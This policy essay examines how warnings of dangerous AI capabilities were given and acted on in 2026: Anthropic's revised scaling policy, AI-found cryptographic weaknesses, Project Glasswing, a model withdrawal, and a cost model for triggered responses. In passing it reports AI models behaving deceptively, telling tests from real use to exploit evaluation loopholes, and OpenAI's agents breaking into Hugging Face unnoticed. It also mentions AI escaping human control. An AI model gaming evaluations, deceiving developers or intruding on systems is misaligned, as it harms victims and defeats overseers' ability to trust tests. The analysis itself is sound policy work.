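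Recognising the trigger proved harder than expected. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the models could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish.

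The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a harsher criticism. It lists promises that people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done the things on the list, and companies have not paused. The argument shows how easily people get used to a warning sign once it arrives. It is weaker as evidence of broken promises, because nobody actually made them, and deception by a model that can do little damage may not justify a pause. An honest commitment would have to specify how capable a deceptive model must be to trigger one.

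### The promise to pause

Anthropic described its early policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with a version that no longer implies the company will pause if it can't provide those safeguards. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the rewrite.

Anthropic's reasons were that the doubts about thresholds had weakened its case for asking others to act, that the American government had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness, and that no company could meet the toughest requirements alone. It also argued that if it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the world would be no safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in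 unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring the threshold crossed could have forced it to pause. An RAF radar operator had no such conflict, since he lost nothing by reporting a raid.

The promise was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, dated October 2024 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

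The new policy keeps the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It moves stronger measures, such as protecting models against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the pause, Anthropic promises to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and to publish a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its version list.

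Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more information in return, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. But they came to prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not have followed, and they doubted that the company would ever have paused.

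Anthropic's point about rivals is sound but incomplete, because a pause could also have worked as a warning. If a leading developer stopped work on a valuable model because it thought the model too dangerous, governments would find the decision much harder to dismiss than a long report with the same conclusion. Dropping the pledge therefore removed a possible warning as well as a possible response.

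Judging by this record, if-then commitments work when the safeguard is affordable and one company can apply it alone. The most dangerous capabilities will probably require expensive measures from several companies at once, and only governments can make commitments to those measures binding.

### Preparing powers in advance

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the capacity to regulate AI now but hold off using most of it. They think that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within about ten years, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. Strict rules now might be the wrong ones and hold back useful work. But if governments wait until the danger is obvious, they will have no time to hire and train people or to write the legal powers those people need.

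Under the plan, governments would require developers to report on their most advanced systems, protect employees who disclose risks, test models before release and share findings with close allies. They would also write legal definitions that regulators could update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the expense to fall on taxpayers. If the plan worked, officials might respond to a warning in weeks rather than the years a new law would take.

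Governments can misuse emergency powers. Because nobody knows what the emergency will look like, the powers have to be broad, and broad powers apply to things their drafters never intended to cover. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that extraordinary measures have severe downsides and that governments should meet a high bar before using them, especially where they threaten democratic accountability. The essay gives the example of nuclear weapons, which have taken decades of diplomacy, constant investment and even military confrontation to control. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Running a downloaded model requires no comparably scarce material, so a government determined to suppress one might have to watch a very large number of people.

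Keeping review rules secret makes abuse harder to detect. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, urged Trump to publish the framework under which federal agencies review advanced models. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether officials have delayed a model because it is dangerous or because they dislike the company.

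This objection applies much more to flexible legal powers than to reporting and testing, which inform officials without letting them stop anyone. A government that refuses to prepare new powers can also still use existing ones, as the Commerce Department did with export controls, which Congress had not designed for that purpose. A law written for AI emergencies could at least include a published test for using it, an expiry date and a quick appeal to a court. But legislators would have to pass it before the emergency, and the present administration prefers companies to police themselves.

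### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would put more of the effort into society's defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists can't work for long, because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls so quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. Controls would have to cover more and more people and would become less effective.

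Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*, a period when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Against hacking, governments could train and support the companies that run critical infrastructure, build the best models' abilities into ordinary defensive software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. Against biological threats, they could improve DNA screening and disease monitoring and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

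Better forecasts can make the buffer start earlier, and short delays before the release of open models can make it end later. In the best case, tests on smaller models might give a little under a year's notice that a new model will have some hacking skill, and open-weight models might follow four to seven months later. The buffer would then last about 15 to 18 months, roughly as long as Illinois is allowing before its first audits. That is enough time to repair a great deal of software but probably too little to replace much of the equipment in power stations and hospitals.

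Toner acknowledges that her plan is weakest if progress is very fast. Several new threats might arrive together and need the same experts and officials, and some defences may take too long. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

Defenders may not know how much of a buffer remains, either. In 2025, Toner thought that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had written that the model behind its Deep Research tool was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them. A year later, Anthropic still couldn't establish whether its newer models posed a high risk. This uncertainty is a poor reason to wait, since better disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment would also be useful in a natural epidemic.

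Toner does not claim that the plan would work against AI systems that escape human control. People have long adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. A hospital can't solve that problem by patching its software, so the response would have to come from the developer or from a government able to make the developer stop.

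## What happened in 2026 when warning was given, and when it was not?

Four episodes in 2026 show how people responded to new AI capabilities with and without advance warning. Anthropic and OpenAI privately told the US government about weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic gave defenders a powerful hacking model before the public could use it. The Commerce Department took two models off the market after their release. Mathematicians had to adjust within months to AI that could do much of their work.

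### Weaknesses in today's encryption

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. It also lets a computer check who signed a piece of software. One common method, RSA, is secure because large numbers are hard to factor, and another relies on a hard problem about elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so in 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, published replacements, known as *post-quantum cryptography*, that use different mathematics.

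An early public sign that AI might threaten cryptography came on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that its researchers, using Claude Mythos Preview, significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, which took a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A machine-checked proof can help verify such a result, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

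*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's AI testers that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer, and the public heard nothing until 2 December. Officials therefore had between ten weeks and a little over five months of notice, depending on when in the summer the talks began. They may have had less notice of the particular weaknesses, because the companies have not revealed when they found them.

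On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other agencies also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

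Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account three days later in a statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

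A weakness of this kind can be important without being usable. Cryptographers call a system broken if someone finds an attack that takes far fewer steps than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. To take an invented example, if a system should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break and a new method takes 2¹⁰⁰, the new method needs about 270 million times fewer steps, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. So the companies could find a real flaw and both governments could still say there was no immediate threat, though the danger is that the next improvement may be just as large.

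### A replacement was already waiting

The government could tell people what to do because the replacement standards and most of the timetable already existed. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that new purchases for national security systems were already required to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, thirty days after the advisory. Google had already set itself a deadline of 2029.

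Reports differ on the deadline for the rest of the federal government. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order in June gave agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, but required the most important systems to change how they agree on keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition, but that date probably refers to those important systems.

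Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. That leaves them less than seven months from the date of their statement. Designing, testing and agreeing on new standards from scratch would have taken far longer. Green saw this advantage in July. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green wrote that because the world was already changing its algorithms, there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking them, unless it undermined all the hard problems at once.

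The advice was still hard to follow in places. The NSA told organisations to list every public-key algorithm they use, modernise the systems that certify digital identities, and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. For systems that can't change yet, it suggested that old algorithms with longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap.

Britain's reaction was calmer. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The NCSC called for urgent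 action but kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to change by the end of 2030.

For some secrets, however, the warning may already be too late. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to decrypt when they can. Suppose a ministry needs four years to switch encryption systems, and its records must stay secret for ten. The last record it sends under the old system must stay secret until year fourteen, so all its records are safe only if a practical attack is at least fourteen years away. Switching sooner protects later messages but not those that someone has already copied.

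### What secrecy did to the warning

Because the government named no algorithms, outsiders tried to work out which ones it meant. Within hours, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's recommendations that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be fine for now (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still told businesses to move quickly.

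Saying so little can be defended, because naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. But a hospital with two engineers needs to know what to replace first. The secrecy may also have achieved less than officials hoped, because if the inference in Valsorda's post is right, foreign mathematicians could have drawn it too. If it is wrong, some defenders may now be replacing the wrong thing first.

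The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian is the sharpest critic of how the government handled the disclosure. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) mainly warns that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems, because it would lack the years of planning and testing that went into fixing computers that couldn't handle the year 2000. Soghoian wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so outsiders can't be sure whether it wants a given weakness fixed or whether it had found these weaknesses first.

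The disclosure quickly changed some plans. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that NIST was considering retiring older algorithms sooner, and that Google's Chrome browser planned to stop trusting certificate authorities that use one common elliptic curve. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. These are changes to plans and prices, and it will take longer to see how many vulnerable systems disappear.

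### Three competitors stop the same research

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic had held off since October, according to one source, and Google had nearly stopped its work in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

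If Reuters is right, three competitors accepted a limit on their work without a new law, and went further than any of them had gone under its own safety policy. The pause was unusually easy to accept because it covered one narrow field, a single agency asked all three companies, and they could keep selling their main products. None of them had to fear that the other two would use the time to get ahead in the same research.

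Companies in other countries had no such agreement. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A long pause could therefore leave American defenders knowing less than their opponents, while a short one gives them time to replace the weak algorithms before there are more details to steal.

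The NSA is now considering longer-lasting rules. Reuters' sources say it may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit customers' ability to look for weaknesses, and insist on seeing important findings first. It isn't clear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work. Seeing findings first would give officials earlier warning, but it would give a code-breaking agency private knowledge of flaws in systems that everyone else still relied on.

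### The lattice results were a separate matter

Two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published separate findings about *lattices*, the regular grids of points whose mathematics underlies the new standards. Many people confused the two, including Otto, whose article linked the advisory to these findings. Anthropic and OpenAI later said the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to the lattice work, and Whitehouse said the two were "not in the same ballpark".

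On 16 November, Anthropic shared the lattice results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. It also told the US government before publishing. This gave the panel fourteen days to prepare its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which came out on the same day as the results.

The main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes them more efficient. At the sizes in use, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. It matters because the work it requires grows more slowly as the lattice gets larger. As an invented example, suppose that for a lattice of size *n*, an old attack takes 2^(*n*/4) steps and a new one takes 2^(3(log₂ *n*)²). With *n* at 1,024, the old attack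 is still better, taking 2²⁵⁶ steps to the new one's 2³⁰⁰. With *n* at 4,096, the old one takes 2¹⁰²⁴ and the new one only 2⁴³². The panel likewise concluded that making the lattice larger adds much less security against quantum attack than cryptographers had believed.

Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography at the highest security level each application can support. It also encouraged developing more alternatives and combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery would not break them all. It expected someone to improve the attack soon.

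On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. This was seventeen days after the panel first saw the results and three days after everyone else did. The speed mattered because the NSA was telling people to move to these standards. If AI had found a practical attack on them in the same week, the government would have had a warning about the old algorithms but no good replacement to recommend.

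Outsiders could also judge this disclosure much more easily, because they knew what Anthropic had found, could read the proofs and could argue about them in public. Anthropic could be open because the attack was so far from practical, so we can learn little from the episode about how to disclose a dangerous attack.

### A hacking model for defenders first

By April, Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help. Instead of selling the model to everyone, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing, so that they could look for and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model.

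The selected defenders had a head start of at most about three weeks over GPT-5.5's paying customers, since OpenAI was selling the model from 23 April, though those customers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The defenders had about five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

The number of flaws the defenders found is a poor measure of the benefit, because a finding protects people only once the flaw has been confirmed and fixed and users have installed the fix. Suppose that 80 per cent of reported flaws are real, software makers fix 60 per cent of those within five months, and 70 per cent of users install each fix. That would remove only about a third of the original exposure. An attacker may also need just one of the remaining flaws, so even a large number of repairs doesn't show how many break-ins the project prevented.

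Organisations outside the project also received warnings, but much less specific ones. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told leaders the timeline was months, not years. It advised boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in late August more than 100 companies repeated the message in an open letter, which singled out hospitals and water treatment plants as targets.

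By then Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3. The clearest call to act came to the hospitals and water companies the letter was concerned with at about the time defenders were losing their advantage over that first generation of models. They could have acted on the April announcement, but they had less to act with then because most of them had no access to the model.

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face got no useful warning of that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI itself did not notice for several days. The day before the open letter, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The "defenders' window" mentioned in the letter doesn't help a victim if the developer doesn't know what its own model is doing.

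In September, OpenAI tried a narrower restriction on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, which it judged had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. This is easier to sustain than withholding the whole model, because the company can earn money from most of it while defenders work with the dangerous part. But it depends on safeguards that can reliably separate the dangerous abilities from the rest.

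### Two models taken off the market

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again nineteen days later, on 1 July. Customers were already using them when the government acted, so if officials had any advance warning, they had not used it to stop the release.

The withdrawal showed that a government could remove a product very quickly, but it is much less clear what the nineteen days achieved. The Five Eyes issued their statement during that time. It named no company, though NTD notes that industry discussion centred on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials may have used the interval to test the models, Anthropic may have added safeguards, or the two sides may simply have negotiated. The dates fit all three explanations. It seems unlikely that the models returned because the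 threat from attackers had eased, since the same month's warning gave a timescale of months rather than years.

Even a short withdrawal could have helped if defenders used the time to repair their systems, but it would have slowed them down if they were using the withdrawn models to find flaws. An order that removes a model from everyone also takes it away from defenders, an outcome Project Glasswing had been designed to avoid.

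Critics see the episode as licensing in practice, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) uses that description in its title. The executive order that Trump had signed ten days before the episode expressly disclaimed any requirement for companies to get official permission before selling a model. But after the withdrawal, any company could see what might happen if it released a model that officials disliked. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

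VandeHei's reporting strengthens the evidence for a general system, which would otherwise be weak, with only two models withdrawn and one held back. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime", though he also calls the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive.

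Both judgements can be right. Testing and delaying a model is much faster than passing a law, but a company can't prepare to meet a standard it hasn't seen. Publishing the standard would solve that problem while keeping individual test results secret.

### Mathematics without a warning system

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results at once. AI threatened the way mathematicians train people, judge their work and decide whom to hire, but there was no attacker and nothing to patch. Governments' reporting laws and clearing houses deal with threats to safety or security, so preparing universities for this fell outside their scope.

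There had been public signs, including the steep rise in FrontierMath scores during the year. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said they were already less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had been a couple of months earlier.

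Almost all of them answered before 6 October, so the release can't explain the result. They were reacting to what AI could already do, or to what they expected it to do next. The survey recorded how people saw their own prospects but did not track what they did later. Those most worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer. Still, it shows that people can receive a warning and be able to do little about it. A doctorate takes several years, and a student halfway through can't easily switch to different training because an AI's test score has risen.

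Theoretical computer scientists, who prove theorems about what computers can do and how quickly, were faster to change their rules. The programme committee of STOC, one of their main conferences, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

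The rules are meant to ensure that somebody understands each proof, which correctness no longer guarantees. They don't limit the total number of papers. STOC's two previous editions had drawn about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November, roughly twice as many. There might have been even more without the rules, but a conference can't find twice as many expert reviewers in a year, and reviewers who rely on AI to keep up may understand the papers less well.

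Hiring raises the same problem over a longer period. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes advice from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A long list of recent papers is now weaker evidence of a candidate's ability. The cut-off date is a good way to respond to a sudden jump because it keeps the old standard for work done under the old conditions.

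These responses were quick by academic standards. A conference committee can rewrite its rules for the next edition without anyone's permission, but nobody has comparable authority over how many mathematicians the world's universities train or what those mathematicians work on.

### How far the cases can be compared

The table sets the lattice results apart from the other cryptography disclosure, because the two had different timetables and very different degrees of openness.

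| Case | Who had the information first | Notice | Response available at the time | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in current encryption | Anthropic and OpenAI, then the US government | Government: about 10 weeks to 5 months before the public | Post-quantum standards | Several companies sped up their switch |
| Lattice results | Anthropic, then outside cryptographers and the government | Cryptographers: 14 days before publication | Stronger settings and combined schemes | NIST kept its standards |
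| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff, then selected defenders | Defenders: about 5 months before a comparable downloadable model | Finding and patching flaws | Time to make repairs; attacks prevented unknown |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Anthropic and its customers | None before release | Export controls | Models returned after 19 days |
| AI-generated mathematics | OpenAI | Public test scores | Changes to conference and hiring rules | New STOC rules; submissions roughly doubled |

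Early warning appears to have worked best in cryptography, which was also the best-prepared field. Engineers had spent years getting ready for quantum computers, and the January deadline for national security purchases would have applied regardless of AI. Some of the companies that hurried in December would have done so anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to bring forward their own migration follows most directly from the disclosure, since they describe it as part of their response.

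In Project Glasswing, by contrast, defenders clearly had access to the model before most attackers had anything like it. The project's effect is hard to measure, though, because software makers fix flaws all the time and nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without it. A fairer test would take similar programs whose developers did and did not get early access, and count the serious flaws left in each when GLM-5.3 came out. This comparison would still be imperfect if Anthropic had chosen the most important software first, because both attackers and defenders pay more attention to it.

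Cryptography will provide a clearer test. By the end of June 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI should have finished moving their systems, and outsiders will be able to check at least the companies' public connections.

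## Where does the comparison with radar hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best as an argument about using resources sparingly. Restricting every powerful model, for instance with a six-month wait before each release, resembles keeping fighters on constant patrol. Allowing most releases and acting when a test shows that a model is dangerous resembles a *scramble*, in which controllers sent up a squadron at short notice once a raid appeared.

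The limited first release of GPT-5.6 briefly restricted a single model. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that officials assessed the model while only "trusted partners" could use it, and that OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. A standing rule would also have applied to Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1, which SpaceXAI and Meta released at about the same time.

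Warning can also save the time of people who are in short supply. Suppose a government has 20 specialists, and a full examination of one model takes ten of them four weeks. If developers release 100 models a year, the specialists can examine only 26. If a quick screening test picks out the 15 most worrying, they can examine all 15 and repeat 11 of the examinations. The same goes for the engineers who build safeguards and for politicians, who can give their full attention to only a few problems at once.

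### When is it cheaper to wait for an alarm?

Let *c* be the monthly cost of constant restriction, and assume that it always prevents the harm. In any month there is a chance *p* of a dangerous jump and a chance *f* of a false alarm. Each triggered response costs *r*. If a jump comes, there is a chance *m* that the warning fails, and society then suffers harm *H*. Triggering is cheaper on average when

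(*p*(1 − *m*) + *f*)*r* + *pmH* < *c*

The first term is the cost of responding to real and false alarms, and the second is the expected harm from jumps that nobody detected in time.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.02, or about one dangerous jump every four years, and *f* is 0.05, or one false alarm every 20 months. A response costs 10, the harm is 1,000 and constant restriction costs 6 a month. If the warning fails one time in five, the triggered policy costs 0.66 a month in responses and 4 in expected harm. The total of 4.66 is less than the cost of constant restriction. If the warning fails half the time, the total rises to 10.6 and constant restriction costs less. The two policies cost the same when the warning fails about 27 per cent of the time. Doing nothing would cost 20 a month, so even a warning system that fails half the time is better than none.

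The table changes the example, keeping constant restriction at 6 a month.

| Change to the example | Monthly cost of triggering | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|
| No change (warning fails 20 per cent of the time) | 4.66 | Triggered |
| Warning fails 50 per cent of the time | 10.6 | Constant |
| False alarms are four times as common | 6.16 | Constant, narrowly |
| Each response costs three times as much | 5.98 | About equal |
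| Dangerous jumps are twice as common | 8.82 | Constant |
| The harm is ten times as great | 40.66 | Constant |
| The harm is ten times as great, but warning fails only 2 per cent of the time | 4.70 | Triggered |

Missed jumps account for most of the loss, which is a reason to make the alarm sensitive. Cutting the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent reduces the loss by about 2 units a month, enough to offset one extra false alarm every five months. But this works only if people keep responding after several false alarms, and Israel's hesitation in October 1973 suggests that they may not.

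The size of the harm matters just as much. Two people could agree on every other estimate and still favour opposite policies if one thinks the worst likely outcome is a run of expensive cyberattacks and the other thinks it is human extinction.

The model assumes that a response always works if the warning comes in time, although *m* could also include the chance that the response fails. It also assumes that dangerous jumps are equally likely every month, but they may become more common as progress speeds up. Constant restriction is assumed to work perfectly, but no rule in one country can do so if a developer abroad releases the same capability. Finally, the model adds the expense of responding to the harm from jumps, even though these fall on different people. The developer pays for most of the response and the public suffers most of the harm, so a developer may prefer to wait for an alarm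 even when constant restriction would be better for everyone else.

Policies can also be combined. If spending 1 a month on better defences halved the harm, the triggered policy would cost 3.66 in total, less than either policy alone. The RAF also combined methods, going back to patrols when raids came in too high for radar to give enough notice.

### A raid ends, but a capability stays

The fighters could land once the bombers had gone home, but a dangerous AI capability is still there the next month, and more people usually have it. Developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts. A triggered response may therefore have to continue permanently. Suppose that each real jump in the example above costs 10 at first and then 2 a month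 for as long as the restriction lasts. The triggered policy then loses its advantage if restrictions last longer than about three and a half years.

A temporary restriction can be enough if defenders use the time to make permanent repairs, such as patching software. This works better for hacking than for biology, because we can't make people immune to a pathogen that nobody has designed yet.

### The developer runs the sensor

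One difference from radar is that AI developers run many of the tests themselves, and a bad result can delay their own products. German pilots could fly under Chain Home's radar, but nobody in the Luftwaffe worked at its stations or influenced how operators read their screens. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

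A developer can test an AI model before training has finished, much earlier than outsiders can, whereas British radar operators couldn't see bombers on the ground in France. Governments can use this earlier warning if they can verify the company's results, which requires letting outsiders repeat the tests and protecting staff who report problems.

Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered what they had found about encryption in 2026. That is encouraging, but the weaknesses were in other people's systems, and finding them was evidence of how good the companies' models were. A developer has much less reason to report that its own model isn't safe to sell.

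### Too few raids to practise on

German aircraft came almost every day in the late summer of 1940, so controllers practised constantly, and the scientists at Fighter Command could trace a failed interception to its cause and try something else the next week. If dangerous jumps in AI come once every few years, the people responding to warnings won't get that kind of practice.

People also have to understand a failure before they can learn from it. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967. Engineers concluded that a wiring fault probably started the fire and that the pure oxygen in the cabin made it far worse. NASA later sent seven missions to land on the Moon, and six succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast,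 the developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it.

Officials can rehearse their response to a capability jump without understanding the model. In 1936 the RAF practised interceptions without an enemy or a working radar chain. A government could give its officials an invented test result, time how long they take to reach someone with the authority to act, and repeat the exercise for each important new model. This would expose problems such as a missing telephone number or an unclear legal power, but it wouldn't show whether evaluators would notice a real capability jump.

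### Rivals and other countries

News of an AI jump can make further jumps come sooner, whereas a radar report of one raid did not hasten others. Competitors learn from the news that something is possible and may be worth a lot of money. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had this effect in October 1957. Within a year, Congress had passed a law greatly increasing funding for American science education, and the two countries were racing into space. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis of events that might persuade governments to act, predicts a similar reaction if AI produces much better drones. Generals who saw one such drone beat ten others would probably want to buy more AI.

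One answer is to warn fewer people, as in the encryption case, though secrecy meant some defenders had to guess. A test result can also be useful to a government without revealing how the developer trained the model, since officials mainly need to know what the model can do.

Fighter Command defended one country, and even there two group commanders quarrelled for months over who should meet a raid. A response to AI may have to work in several countries whose governments distrust one another. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on one, and gives nuclear weapons as an example of the second. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it and had its own bomb by 1949. Effective treaties came only after about two decades and a near-disaster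 over Cuba. Both governments understood the danger, yet the last binding limit on American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

The early signs for AI are similar. Linford (2026) reports in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* that twenty countries and the European Union asked the United Nations in September 2026 for a watchdog with the power to verify that states and companies follow the rules. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, did not join them, and OpenAI promoted an American-led alternative.

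Some responses do not need a treaty, however. A Spanish hospital can patch its software whatever Washington and Beijing decide. One government's restriction can also delay the spread of a capability, because so few countries have companies at the frontier. The delay lasts until foreign developers catch up, which has recently taken about four to seven months for hacking. That is long enough to make repairs, but it does not replace an agreement if the danger comes from the most advanced models themselves.

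### Would anyone agree that the alarm was real?

Once the filter room's staff had identified a formation as German bombers, nobody disputed that it was a threat. With almost any AI capability, people can argue about whether it is harmful, because the skill that helps a criminal break into a bank also helps the bank find its own weak points. If-then commitments are meant to address this by settling the response before there is a result to argue about.

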